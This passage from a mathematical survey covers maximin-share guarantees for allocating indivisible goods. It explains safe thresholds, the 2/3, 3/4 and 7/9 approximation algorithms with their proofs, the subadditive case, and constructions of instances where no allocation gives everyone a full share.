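After the three small goods leave, the rest is worth 9 to Ben, which is more than two full shares. He has plenty of value left, but he can't divide it evenly. If all the goods were small, departures would actually help the agents who stay. Scale Ben's values so that his MMS is 1 and his total is n, suppose that no good is worth more than 1/3, and set the threshold at 2/3. If k bundles worth less than 2/3 leave, more than n − 2k/3 remains. Ben can fill bundles one at a time, adding goods until each reaches 2/3. Each bundle was below 2/3 before its last good, so it ends up below 1. After he has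 filled n − k − 1 bundles, more than

$$n-\tfrac{2k}{3}-(n-k-1) \;=\; 1+\tfrac{k}{3}$$

is left for the last one. That is more than he needs, and the surplus grows with each departure.

So the worst cases need large goods, and a general construction shows how the number of agents comes in. Let n be odd and suppose that Ben's MMS partition has n bundles worth 1, each made of one large good worth 1 − x and some small goods worth x. Now (n − 1)/2 agents leave with all the small goods. The other (n + 1)/2 agents have n large goods between them, which is one short of two each, so some bundle has only one large good and is worth 1 − x. For this to keep Ben's RMMS down to 1 − x, each departing bundle must be worth no more than that to him. The small goods are worth nx in total, so the worst case has

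$$\frac{2n}{n-1}\,x = 1-x, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1-x=\frac{2n}{3n-1}.$$

With three agents, one departing agent has to take the small goods from all three bundles. A large good is then worth three times as much as the small goods in its bundle, which splits each share into 3/4 and 1/4. With five agents, two departing agents take the small goods from five bundles, or two and a half bundles each. With very many agents, each departing agent takes the small goods from barely more than two bundles. The small goods in each bundle can then be worth almost half as much as the large good, and the split approaches 2/3 and 1/3. The ratio therefore falls as agents are added, but not below 2/3.

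The small goods must also fit exactly into the departing bundles. For five agents, Qin uses five goods worth 5 each, four worth 2 each and two worth 1 each. Four bundles of 5 + 2 and one of 5 + 1 + 1 give an MMS of 7. The small goods can also form two bundles of 2 + 2 + 1, worth 5 each. If two agents leave with these bundles, the other three must share the five goods worth 5, and one of them gets only 5. In general, such an example needs about two and a half goods per agent. If all the small goods were worth the same, the number of goods would have to grow with the square of n.

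Adding one more agent to make n even doesn't lower the ratio further. With four agents, the matching example has five goods worth 3 and three worth 1. One bundle of the MMS partition is 3 + 3 and the others are 3 + 1, so the MMS is still 4. If one agent leaves with all three small goods, the other three agents have five large goods, again one short of two each. The construction can't make use of the extra agent. If n were even and there were only n large goods, then after half the agents left, the other half could take exactly two large goods each.

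### The 2/3 guarantee

Since every agent can get her RMMS, every agent can get at least 2d/(3d − 1) of her MMS, which is always more than 2/3. Procaccia and Wang proved this guarantee in 2014, before the RMMS was introduced, with a recursive procedure of the same kind, which Amanatidis and colleagues describe. Procaccia and Wang's condition was on the total value of the goods that had left. They looked for the largest λ such that, whenever ℓ agents leave with goods that Ben values at no more than ℓλ times his MMS in total, he can cut the rest into n − ℓ bundles each worth at least λ times his MMS. After a long technical analysis, they found that this λ is 2d/(3d − 1).

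Bundles that are each worth less than λ times Ben's MMS also satisfy this condition on the total. The RMMS must therefore be at least as large a fraction of his MMS, and it might have been larger, because a limit on each bundle is stricter than a limit on the total. Qin's examples show that in the worst case it is no larger.

The 2014 procedure was fast only for a fixed number of agents, because it searched through all groups of agents to decide who should leave in each round, and the number of groups doubles with each new agent. Amanatidis and colleagues replaced the search with a standard matching computation, which finds a suitable group quickly. Since nobody knows how to compute exact maximin shares quickly, their algorithm guarantees any fraction below 2/3 in polynomial time, for any number of agents.

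*Fair Enough* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang, 2018) uses a different proof to reach the same guarantee, 2n/(3n − 1), for odd n and a slightly lower one for even n. Any agent who values a single good at the target fraction of her MMS takes it and leaves. If only two agents remain, they cut and choose. Otherwise, the agents each pick one good in order and then a second in reverse order. If an agent's second good and two unclaimed goods would together reach her target, she leaves with those three, and the others return their goods and pick again. Once nobody can leave this way, the procedure gives out the remaining goods one at a time to agents whom nobody envies, much as in Barman and Krishnamurthy's method.

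This proof uses the decline with n. When some agents leave early with single goods, the others form a smaller group whose target fraction is at least as high, so it is enough to prove the claim for groups in which nobody leaves early. A similar argument isn't available for α_n, because nobody knows whether α_n is monotone.

Kurokawa and colleagues also used the result in the goods-division tool on Spliddit, a free fair-division website, so that the site could always offer each agent more than 2/3 of her MMS. In 2016 Spliddit switched to a method that maximizes the product of the agents' values.

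Computing an agent's RMMS is NP-hard, and so is finding the partitions that the lone divider needs. *Polynomial Algorithms for Simultaneous Share-Based and Envy-Based Guarantees* (Akrami, Ashuri and Mehlhorn, 2026) avoids both problems by using a slightly lower threshold that is easy to compute. The divider can then go through the remaining goods from most to least valuable, adding each to the bundle currently worth least. This gives her enough acceptable bundles, however many bundles worth less than the threshold have already been taken.

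Their threshold is at least 2n/(3n − 1) of the AnyPrice share, a more demanding standard than the MMS. To define this share, suppose the goods have prices that add up to 1 and the agent has a budget of 1/n. Her AnyPrice share is the value of the best bundle she can afford under the worst possible prices. It is at least her MMS because the n bundles of her MMS partition cost 1 in total, so she can always afford at least one of them.

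### What the ratios say about α_n

These ratios limit what we can prove with the lone divider's invariant, but they are not upper bounds on α_n. Qin shows that the RMMS is the highest threshold that is safe in the sense above, so no proof that relies only on safe thresholds can guarantee more than 2d/(3d − 1) of the MMS. Other proofs already do better: *Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Few Agents* gives the best known guarantees as 11/12 for three agents and 7/9 for any number of agents. Proofs by Feige and Grinberg and by Lin and colleagues show that α_n tends to 1 as n grows, even though the RMMS ratio falls.

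| Agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 or 8 | every n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst RMMS, as a fraction of MMS | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | 7/10 | above 2/3 |
| Best fraction proved for everyone | 1 | 11/12 | 4/5 | 7/9 ≈ 0.778 | 7/9 | 7/9 |

The two rows differ because a low RMMS comes from one agent's valuation and the most harmful departures possible, whether or not the other agents would want those bundles. An upper bound on α_n needs actual agents whose valuations leave at least one of them short in every allocation. If all three agents had Ben's valuation of 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, each could get 3 + 1, which is the full maximin share.

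Even when a harmful departure is possible, it may be avoidable. Suppose that Carol has the same values as Ben, and Ann values the goods differently:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben and Carol | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone's MMS is 4. Suppose they all use it as their threshold. Ann cuts the goods into {a}, {b, c} and {d, e, f}, each worth 4 to her. Ben and Carol value these bundles at 3, 6 and 3, so both accept only {b, c}, and Ann must take one of the others. If she takes {d, e, f}, Ben and Carol must split a, b and c, which they value at 3 each, so one of them gets only 3. But if she takes {a}, they can have {b, d} and {c, e, f}, worth 4 and 5 to them, and everyone gets at least 4.

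The RMMS definition allows for the bad choice as well as the good one. Amanatidis and colleagues' proof of 7/8 for three agents exceeds 3/4 because Ben only needs to be safe against the better of Ann's two possible departures. Larger groups have many more possible departures to compare, and Qin lists as an open problem whether some other invariant could take procedures of this kind past the barrier.

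### Subadditive values: a fall to 1/n

The lone divider also gives a guarantee for agents with subadditive valuations, under which two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. This allows for goods that partly replace each other, like two cameras, but not for goods that are only useful together, like a left and a right shoe. Feige proved that the RMMS is then at least 1/n of the MMS, so an allocation that gives everyone 1/n of her MMS always exists.

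To see why, suppose that an agent's MMS is 1, her threshold is 1/n, and k bundles that she values at less than 1/n have left. At most n − 1 bundles can have left, so by subadditivity the departed goods are worth less than (n − 1)/n to her in total. Take any bundle P of her MMS partition. It was worth at least 1, and the part of it that left was worth less than (n − 1)/n, so subadditivity gives

$$v(\text{what is left of } P)\;\ge\; v(P)-v(\text{what left } P)\;>\;1-\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac1n .$$

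All n bundles of her partition are therefore still worth more than 1/n. She needs only n − k bundles, so she can merge some of them without lowering their value.

Feige's own proof takes a different route and shows slightly more, namely that an agent gets at least 1/n of her MMS in any allocation where her envy toward another bundle disappears if we take one good out of it. Taking one such good from each of the other n − 1 bundles removes n − 1 goods, so at least one of the n bundles in her MMS partition loses nothing. That bundle is worth at least her MMS, and all its goods come from her own bundle and the n − 1 reduced ones, none of which she values above her own. By subadditivity it is worth at most n times her own bundle, so her own bundle is worth at least 1/n of her MMS.

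The RMMS can't guarantee more than 1/n of the MMS, even for submodular valuations, a narrower class in which an extra good adds less to a bundle the more the bundle already contains. Akrami and colleagues show this with n² goods in n groups of n, and an agent who values a bundle at the number of groups it contains goods from. With three agents, the goods could be three apples, three loaves and three cheeses. The agent can make three bundles with one of each food, so her MMS is 3. But if one agent leaves with all the apples and another with all the loaves, she values each of those bundles at 1, and the three cheeses left for her are also worth only 1. No threshold above 1 can be guaranteed, so her RMMS is 1, a third of her MMS. With n agents and n groups, the same kind of departures reduce the fraction to 1/n.

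The example works because every bundle in its division is worth only 1. The RMMS can't be more than the value of the best bundle in any division of the goods into n bundles. If it were, every bundle would be worth less than the RMMS, but after n − 1 of them were removed, the last would have to be worth at least the RMMS. Under additive values, this limit is never below the MMS, because the best bundle is worth at least the average, which is at least the MMS. Under submodular values, the limit can fall below the MMS because a division can fill every bundle with goods that mostly duplicate each other.

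Some valuations without complementarities avoid this problem. If an agent values a bundle only for its best good, her RMMS and MMS both equal the value of her n-th best good, however many agents there are. As with additive values, the fall to 1/n applies only to what safe thresholds can guarantee. If everyone has the valuation from the food example, each agent can take one of each food and get her full MMS. Akrami and colleagues note that for submodular valuations, other methods guarantee everyone at least 10/27 of her MMS for any n, which is more than 1/n for three or more agents.

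## What fraction can be guaranteed whatever the number of agents?

Safe thresholds guarantee every agent more than 2/3 of her maximin share, but they can't guarantee much more for large groups. The proofs that reach 3/4 and then 7/9 instead combine valid reductions, which give some agents small bundles of valuable goods and remove them from the problem, with bag filling, which divides the less valuable goods that remain. These proofs give the best known guarantees for five or more agents, except when the group is very large.

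### A proof that everyone can get half

We rescale each agent's values so that her MMS is 1. The goods are then worth at least n to her in total. For a target α, we say that an agent accepts a bundle if it is worth at least α to her.

A valid reduction gives one agent a bundle worth at least α of her MMS, then removes her and the bundle. It must not lower any other agent's MMS when this is recalculated for the remaining goods and one fewer agent. If each remaining agent can then get α of her new MMS, everyone in the original group can get α of their original MMS. The simplest valid reduction gives an agent a single good, as in the proofs for three and four agents.

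Bag filling starts with an empty bag and adds goods one at a time until some agent accepts it. She leaves with the bag, and the process repeats with a new one. If the last good added is very valuable, too little may remain for the other agents.

Together these tools guarantee everyone half of her MMS. Agents leave with single goods worth at least 1/2 to them until no remaining agent values any remaining good that highly. If k agents remain, each still has an MMS of at least 1, so the remaining goods are worth at least k to her in total. Each good is worth less than 1/2 to her.

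The next step is to fill bags with a target of 1/2. If Ben is one of the agents still waiting, each bag that someone else has taken was worth less than 1/2 to him before its last good went in, because otherwise it would have been complete already. The last good added less than 1/2, so the bag is worth less than 1 to him. After j bags have gone, the goods left are worth at least k − j to Ben, which is at least 1 as long as he is waiting. That is enough for the next bag to reach 1/2 for him, so the goods never run out before everyone has a bag.

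This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of agents, because each agent who departs takes goods worth less than 1 to Ben and leaves one fewer agent to serve. Ghodsi and colleagues showed that the same argument works for any target α if no good is worth more than 1 − α to anyone.

### The goods that stand in the way of 3/4

With a target of 3/4, bag filling needs every good to be worth at most 1/4, but letting agents leave with single goods removes only goods worth 3/4 or more. Goods worth between 1/4 and 3/4 can make the procedure fail. Suppose three agents all value six goods at 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, so each agent's MMS is 1. If the goods go into the bags from most to least valuable, the first bag gets two goods worth 0.7 each and the second gets one worth 0.7 and one worth 0.3. Only 0.6 is left for the third agent.

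Ghodsi and colleagues, who proved the 3/4 guarantee first, used valid reductions to remove some of these goods, but a major part of their algorithm deals with the ones that remain, and the analysis is very long. Garg and Taki found a much simpler way. They assume an ordered instance and number the goods 1, 2, 3 and so on from most to least valuable. Agents then leave with any of four bundles that they value at 3/4 or more:

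| Bundle | Why nobody else's MMS falls | What holds once nobody accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| good 1 | it lies in only one bundle of her partition | every good is worth less than 3/4 |
| goods n and n + 1 | two of the best n + 1 goods share a bundle | goods from n + 1 on are worth less than 3/8 |
| goods 2n − 1, 2n and 2n + 1 | three of the best 2n + 1 goods share a bundle | goods from 2n + 1 on are worth less than 1/4 |
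| goods 1 and 2n + 1 | the two are worth less than 1 together | if good 1 is worth more than 5/8, goods from 2n + 1 on are worth less than 1/8 |

Here n is the number of agents still present, so the bundles change each time an agent leaves. The algorithm always tries the bundles in the table's order.

The argument for goods n and n + 1 uses the pigeonhole principle. If three agents remain, Ben's MMS partition has three bundles, so two of the four best goods must be in the same one. Swapping those two for goods 3 and 4 puts goods 3 and 4 in one bundle. No other bundle loses value, because each good it gives up is replaced by one at least as valuable. Another agent can then leave with goods 3 and 4, and the rest of that bundle can be added to the other two. The argument for goods 2n − 1, 2n and 2n + 1 is the same with three goods instead of two.

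The argument for the bundle of goods 1 and 2n + 1 is different. By the time the algorithm tries this bundle, good 1 is worth less than 3/4 to everyone and good 2n + 1 less than 1/4. So the pair is worth less than 1 to Ben, and merging what is left of the bundles the two goods came from keeps his MMS from falling, as in the proof for four agents.

Once no agent accepts any of these bundles, at most 2n goods are worth 1/4 or more to any agent. Garg and Taki put the 2n most valuable goods into n bags, pairing good 1 with good 2n, good 2 with good 2n − 1, and so on down to goods n and n + 1. They take the bags one at a time, adding small goods if needed until someone accepts the bag.

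If Ben values none of the starting bags above 1, the earlier argument still works. A bag given away without additions is worth at most 1 to him, and a bag that needed additions is worth less than 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 to him.

The harder case is when Ben values some starting bag above 1. The less valuable good in it is worth less than 3/8 to him, so the other is worth more than 5/8, and by the last row of the table each of his small goods is worth less than 1/8. Small goods go only into bags that Ben values below 3/4, since he would accept any other bag as it stands. Let ℓ be the number of starting bags he values below 3/4, and let x be the total value needed to raise them all to exactly 3/4. Each bag overshoots 3/4 by less than 1/8, so small goods worth x + ℓ/8 to him are enough to fill these bags.

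Garg and Taki show that the small goods are always worth at least x + ℓ/8. Every bundle in Ben's MMS partition must be worth at least 1, not just 3/4. If the partition paired the best 2n goods as the bags do, the ℓ poor pairs alone would need x + ℓ/4 in small goods. Another partition can reduce this by moving some goods from pairs worth more than 1 into poor pairs. But each move leaves behind a single large good worth less than 3/4, and that bundle then needs more than 1/4 in small goods. Counting both effects, the partition always needs at least x + ℓ/8 in small goods.

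Ben's own bag only has to reach 3/4, so waste on it doesn't matter, and the procedure needs only x + ℓ/8 − 1/8. The spare 1/8 lets Garg and Taki raise the target above 3/4, but only by an amount that depends on n.

### Why the number of agents enters the bound

Suppose the target is 3/4 + δ for some small δ. Good 1 can now be worth almost 3/4 + δ to Ben without anyone accepting it, and good 2n + 1 almost a third of that. Their total can be almost

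$$\tfrac43\left(\tfrac34+\delta\right)=1+\tfrac43\,\delta .$$

If another agent leaves with these two goods, Ben's merged bundle may be worth only 1 − 4δ/3, so the departure is no longer a valid reduction. A later departure can lower the value of the same bundle again. As many as n − 1 agents can leave before Ben, so his possible loss grows with n. The reserve that has to cover this loss is the same for every n, so δ has to shrink as n grows.

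Garg and Taki track the loss by adding dummy goods, which exist only in the proof and go to nobody. These goods make up for whatever the remaining agents have lost through the higher target. With δ = 1/(12n), the losses from up to n − 1 such departures add up to less than 1/9, however large n is. This gives the guarantee of 3/4 + 1/(12n) mentioned earlier.

*Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* (Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2023) improved this to

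$$\frac34+\min\left\{\frac1{36},\;\frac{3}{16n-4}\right\}.$$

The guarantee for n agents is 3/4 + min(1/36, 3/(16n − 4)). The two terms in the minimum are equal at n = 7, so the guarantee is 3/4 + 1/36 = 7/9 for up to seven agents. It then falls toward 3/4, to about 0.774 for eight agents, 0.759 for twenty and 0.752 for a hundred.

This decline comes from the method of proof. In the accounting above, Ben loses nearly the largest possible amount at every departure, the losses all fall on the same bundle, and he recovers none of them. No known family of instances produces such losses under every possible allocation, and later proofs show that 7/9 is achievable for every n.

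### Guarantees that hold for every n

Akrami and Garg (2024) were the first to prove a constant above 3/4 for all n, namely 3/4 + 3/3836. Since 3836 = 16 · 240 − 4, this constant equals the earlier bound at n = 240. It therefore improved the guarantee only for more than 240 agents, and by less than a thousandth of the maximin share. It mattered because it showed that 3/4 was not the limit for large groups.

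Akrami and Garg allowed agents to leave with goods 1 and 2, a pair that can lower the MMS of those who stay, and showed that this loss is bounded. Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025) report in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* that the analysis is tight for that algorithm, so a better constant required a different one. Theirs guarantees 10/13, or about 0.769. At n = 10 this equals the bound that falls as n grows, so it was an improvement for groups of eleven or more.

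One of their changes is to make harmful departures reveal something useful about the agents they harm. Garg and Taki let an agent leave with good 1 and good 2n + 1. Heidari and colleagues replace good 2n + 1 with the least valuable good x, from 2n + 1 on, for which some agent still accepts the pair. Suppose that this lowers Ben's MMS. Then

- he values goods 1 and x at more than 1 together, since otherwise he could merge two bundles without loss;
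- he values goods 1 and x + 1 at less than 10/13, since nobody accepts that pair.

So good x is worth at least 3/13 more to him than good x + 1. But good x is worth less than 10/39 to him, because nobody accepts goods 2n − 1, 2n and 2n + 1 together. Good x + 1 and every good after it are therefore each worth less than 1/39 to him. Ben has lost part of his MMS, but his small goods are now worth so little that a bag wastes very little value when it overshoots.

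After the early departures leave n′ agents, Heidari and colleagues classify each original agent as green if she values good 2n′ + 1 at 3/13 or more, and red otherwise. When at least n/√2 agents (about 71%) are green, red agents get priority whenever several agents accept the same bag; otherwise green agents do. The two cases also start with different bags. The cutoff between the cases is a fixed proportion of the agents, and neither case has a loss that grows with n.

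The priority must also apply to the agents who left early, but nobody knows an agent's color until the early departures are over. Heidari and colleagues therefore fix the bundles first and decide later who gets them. They draw a graph linking each bundle to every agent who accepts it, then choose a matching that covers all the bundles and includes as many agents of the preferred color as possible. They also adjust the agents' valuations inside the proof, using what they call calibration functions, so that an agent's MMS under the adjusted values does not fall when others leave.

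### The 7/9 algorithm

Huang and Zhou (2025), in *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*, raised the universal guarantee to 7/9. Groups of up to seven agents already had this guarantee, so the gain is for groups of eight or more:

| Agents | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Taki | 0.767 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Akrami, Garg and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.751 |
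| Akrami and Garg | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| Heidari and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Huang and Zhou | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.778 |

Their algorithm no longer has separate phases for early departures and bag filling. Each agent has a target, which for now is her MMS, and accepts any bundle worth at least 7/9 of it. In every round, k is the number of agents still waiting, and the remaining goods are renumbered from most to least valuable. One agent leaves per round, as follows:

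1. If someone accepts goods 1 and k + 1, the algorithm checks whether anyone accepts good 1 alone, then goods k and k + 1, then goods 2k − 1, 2k and 2k + 1. The first bundle that somebody accepts goes to that agent. If there is none, good 1 leaves with the least valuable partner that still makes an acceptable pair.
2. If nobody accepts goods 1 and k + 1 but someone accepts goods 1, k + 1 and 2k + 1, the algorithm again tries goods 2k − 1, 2k and 2k + 1. If nobody accepts them, good 1 leaves with two other goods, chosen as far down the list as possible.
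3. If nobody accepts either combination, the algorithm tries the four goods from 3k − 2 to 3k + 1. If nobody accepts those, it puts goods 1, k + 1 and 2k + 1 in a bag and adds goods 3k + 1, 3k + 2 and so on, in order, until someone accepts.

Choosing the least valuable partners keeps better goods for later rounds. But some remaining agents may value the removed bundle at more than a full share, so the proof must show that enough goods are left to give them their guaranteed fraction.

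### A private record for each agent

To show that Ben eventually gets a bundle he accepts, Huang and Zhou track how he could still divide the remaining goods. They call this division his witness allocation. The algorithm never computes it.

The record starts as Ben's MMS partition, with some values lowered so that every bundle is worth exactly 1. While k agents are waiting, the record has k bundles. Its items need not be the remaining goods, but for every j, the j-th most valuable item in the record must be worth no more to Ben than the j-th most valuable remaining good.

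When another agent leaves, Huang and Zhou delete items from the record that rank at least as high as the goods she took, so the comparison with the real goods still holds. They then reorganize the remaining items into k − 1 bundles. A valid reduction would require all these bundles to be worth 1, but here they may be worth somewhat less.

A three-agent example with seventeen goods shows how a shortfall arises. Each agent's MMS is 1, so each needs goods worth at least 42/54. In the first round, agent 1 leaves with goods 1 and 4, which agent 2 values at 55/54. These goods are in different bundles in agent 2's record. Merging what is left of those two bundles gives one worth 2 − 55/54 = 53/54, which is 1/54 less than 1. Her third bundle is still worth 1. Agent 3 values goods 1 and 4 at 51/54, so her merged bundle is worth 57/54.

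In the second round, the bag starts with goods 2, 5 and 7. Adding good 9 makes the bag worth 47/54 to agent 3, who takes it, and 39/54 to agent 2. The one bundle left in agent 2's record is now worth 53/54 + 1 − 39/54 = 68/54. Agent 2 ends up with goods 3, 6, 8, 10 and 11, which are worth 44/54 to her. The unused goods can go to anyone.

With more agents, such shortfalls could accumulate as they did in the earlier analysis. At a target of 7/9, δ is 1/36, so the loss of 4δ/3 per departure is 1/27. Huang and Zhou prevent this accumulation by moving value between the bundles of the record. They call items worth at least 2/9 pebbles, items worth less than 4/27 water, and items in between ice. They keep pebbles whole in the record but can split water among bundles in any proportion. When a bundle runs low, they can swap some of its water for a pebble from a bundle with several.

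These exchanges keep every shortfall within a limit that doesn't depend on the number of agents. In one of the main cases, where there is no ice left and there are more than two pebbles per bundle on average, the limits are:

| Pebbles in the bundle | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2/27 |
| 3 | 1/27 |
| 4 or more | 0 |

The difficulty is keeping the exchanges possible. If a bundle's water is used to cover one shortfall, the bundle may have nothing left to exchange at the next departure, so Huang and Zhou also have to maintain minimum amounts of water. Most of the long case analysis comes from this requirement and the different combinations of pebbles and ice.

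By the first round in which the algorithm has to fill a bag, the record can be arranged so that every bundle is worth more than 7/9 + Δ, where Δ is the value of the largest item that isn't a pebble. Each bundle then contains one of the k best items, one of the next k and one of the k after that, with water for the rest. The remaining proof resembles the one for 1/2. The algorithm can't run out of goods while Ben is waiting, because the starting bag and all the goods available to add to it are together worth at least as much to him as the first bundle of his record. If another agent takes the bag, Ben valued it at less than 7/9 before the last good was added, so the matching items in his record are worth less than 7/9 + Δ. A single bundle can therefore cover them, and the other bundles keep their full value for the next round.

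Huang and Zhou also checked their main results with the proof assistant Lean.

### Finding the allocation without knowing anyone's MMS

An efficient algorithm can't start from exact maximin shares, so Huang and Zhou start each agent's target at her proportional share, which is never less than her maximin share. They run the algorithm, lower the targets of any agents left without a bundle, and run it again from the beginning.

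This works because anyone whose target is at most her MMS gets at least 7/9 of that target, whatever the other targets are. If Ben gets nothing, his target must have been above his MMS. His new target is 9/7 of the value of the best bundle he rejected in the failed run. Apart from exact ties, this is the lowest target at which he would still have rejected all the same bundles.

Ben's new target can't be below his MMS. Suppose it were, and we repeated the failed run with his target set at exactly his MMS. He would reject everything he rejected before, since even the best of those bundles is worth less than 7/9 of his MMS. He would also accept everything he accepted before, since his target is now lower. The run would go exactly as before and leave him with nothing, which contradicts the guarantee. So no target ever falls below the agent's MMS, and a successful run gives everyone at least 7/9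 of her MMS.

With m goods, this takes at most on the order of n⁵m⁴ runs and n⁷m⁵ steps. The method is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of agents and goods, not on how large the values are. Garg and Taki had already given a strongly polynomial method for 3/4, with a bound of about nm(n⁴ + log m) steps. For ten agents and fifty goods, ignoring constant factors, that is about five million steps, against about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the 7/9 method. Both are worst-case bounds, and actual runs may be much shorter.

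Huang and Zhou developed the existence proof in 2025 without AI. While revising it, they found errors in the first version with help from AI models and corrected them. One of the models, GPT-6.1 Pro, proposed the construction behind the strongly polynomial method.

### Where 7/9 is tight

An example with three agents who have the same valuation shows that the algorithm can't guarantee more than 7/9 of the MMS. Each agent values two large goods at 7/9 each, three goods at 1/3 each, and many tiny goods at 4/9 in total. The MMS is 1, because the goods can be split into two bundles that each contain one large good and tiny goods worth 2/9, and a third bundle that contains the three goods worth 1/3 each.

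The first two agents each get one large good, worth exactly 7/9. The third gets the three goods worth 1/3 each, a full share. The leftover tiny goods would be just enough to bring the first two agents up to 1, but the algorithm allows leftovers to go to anyone, so the third agent may get them all.

This example limits the algorithm but does not rule out a higher α_n, because agents with identical valuations can always all get their full shares. Even a simple rule that gives leftovers to whoever has the least would solve this example. A universal guarantee above 7/9 therefore remains possible, up to the upper bound of 20/21 from the four-agent case. Huang and Zhou suggest looking for other conditions under which a departing bundle may exceed a remaining agent's full share, and for records that need fewer cases to maintain.

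## How much must be lost when there are many agents?

The bad instances for three and four agents limit any guarantee that has to hold for every n, but they don't determine how much a thousand agents must lose. An upper bound on α_n for a large n needs a bad instance with n agents. Extending a small bad instance by adding agents, and one very valuable good for each added agent, usually doesn't produce one, because the extra goods can go to the original agents.

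### Who is left with the contested goods

In the nine-good instance, R, C and U each have an MMS of 40, and no allocation gives all three a full share. If we add a fourth agent with the same valuation as R, and a diamond worth 40 to everyone, every MMS is still 40, but everyone can now get a full share. C takes the diamond, and U takes the bottom row of the nine goods, which is worth 42 to her. The two agents with R's valuation take one each of the top two rows, which are worth 40 each to them.

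The choice of who gets the diamond also determines who shares the contested goods. Here two of the three remaining agents have the same valuation, which is enough for all three to get full shares. The eleven-good instance for four agents also stops forcing a loss when one agent is added. If a fifth agent joins with one of the two existing valuations, at least three of the five agents have the same valuation. Those three and one other agent can share the eleven goods with full shares for all four, and the remaining agent gets the diamond.

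Giving each added agent her own valuation only delays this. In the nine-good case, every group of three agents would have to be in conflict, and 60 agents form 34,220 such groups. Feige (2026), in *On MMS allocations with few items*, quotes a bound by Halvard Hummel: with n agents and at most n + c goods, everyone can get a full share if n is at least 0.6597^c · c!. The nine-good instance has six more goods than agents, and adding one diamond with each new agent keeps c at 6. The bound is then 59.3, so from 60 agents on, everyone can get a full share whatever the valuations. For the eleven-good instance, where c is 7, the same holds from 275 agents on.

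So the contested part of a bad instance has to grow with n, and whichever agents are left to share it must still be in conflict. If c agents share the contested goods, at most c − 2 agents can have the same valuation, because c − 1 agents with the same valuation could share the goods with any other agent without conflict. An instance with only two valuations therefore needs a contested part large enough for about half the agents. If the contested part is much smaller, the instance needs many different valuations.

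### Rows against columns

Kurokawa and colleagues built the first bad instances for every n from four up, using two valuations. They place the goods on the diagonal, bottom row and right-hand column of an n-by-n grid. Every row and column is worth 1 in total. Row agents can divide the goods by row, and column agents by column, into bundles worth 1 each. Tiny adjustments to the values ensure that no other division into n bundles makes every bundle worth exactly 1.

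Column agents value each good in the right-hand column slightly less than the grid's value, except for the bottom corner, which they value more. They still value each column at 1, but they value every row except the bottom one at slightly less than 1. If there are two column agents, dividing the grid into rows gives at least one of them less than 1. The same happens to two row agents if the grid is divided into columns, so the instance needs at least two agents of each type.

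The loss in this construction is tiny because the values halve from row to row. The top right good is worth only about 1/2^(n−1), and the amount subtracted from its value for column agents must be smaller. A column agent loses at most this amount when the goods are divided into rows, so the loss is below 1/2^(n−1).

Feige and colleagues replaced the halving values with whole numbers of moderate size. For four agents, their starting grid has thirteen goods:

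| | Left column | 2nd column | 3rd column | Right-hand column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 2nd row | 6 | 4 | | 7 |
| 3rd row | 6 | | 4 | 7 |
| Bottom row | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Every row and column adds up to 17. The agents' valuations start from these numbers multiplied by 4, so a full share is 68. Row agents subtract 1 from each of the three goods worth 20 in the bottom row and add 3 to the corner. Column agents do the same in the right-hand column.

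Suppose that everyone gets at least 68. The adjustments can add at most 3 to a bundle, so each bundle must be worth at least 17 in the starting grid, and since the grid's total is 68, each is worth exactly 17. This number is odd, and only six goods have odd values: the three 5s in the bottom row, and the 1 and the two 7s in the right-hand column. So three bundles contain one odd good each and the fourth contains three. That leaves these possibilities for the fourth bundle:

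- Its odd goods all come from the right-hand column. They add up to 15, so the bundle also needs the corner, and the other three bundles get one 5 each. At least one of the two row agents has a bundle with a 5, which is worth 67 to her.
- Its odd goods all come from the bottom row. Then a column agent ends up with 67 in the same way.
- It has odd goods from both places but not the corner. Then it is worth at most 67 to anyone.
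- It has odd goods from both places and the corner. The only such bundle worth 17 is 5 + 5 + 1 + 2 + 4, and the remaining goods don't split into three bundles worth 17.

In every case, someone gets at most 67/68 of their maximin share. This is a stronger bound than the 255/256 given by the rounded formula 1 − 1/n⁴ at n = 4. For a grid with n rows, the loss is one unit out of n²(n − 2)² + n.

Earlier bad instances, including those of Kurokawa and colleagues, allowed only the row and column divisions to be exact. Feige and colleagues noticed that the argument still works with many other exact divisions, as long as each one breaks up the bottom row or the right-hand column in a harmful way. Allowing these divisions lets them use much smaller values.

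For larger groups, both papers add extra agents with one valuable good each, choosing the numbers so that it doesn't matter who gets these goods. With ten agents, Feige and colleagues use a seven-row grid and three extra goods, each worth a full share. Five agents are row agents and five are column agents. Even if all three extra goods go to row agents, the two row agents and five column agents who remain are still in conflict. The loss is 1/1,232 for ten agents and 1/6,760,052 for a hundred.

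### One codeword for each agent

When nearly every agent has a different valuation, the contested part can be much smaller. In a simple example from Feige, three agents share one large good and four small ones. Every agent values the large good at 4, which is her full share. The small goods can be split into two pairs in exactly three ways, and each agent prefers a different split. She values each pair in her preferred split at 4 and any other pair at 3. Whichever agent takes the large good, the other two want different splits, so one of them gets at most 3.

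The same idea works with eighteen small goods, which can be split into two halves in 24,310 ways. That is enough for 24,310 agents, one of whom always gets at most 17/18 of her maximin share. But the valuations in this example are submodular, not additive. With additive values, two remaining agents could always divide the contested goods by cut and choose, so a similar example needs more than two agents to share those goods.

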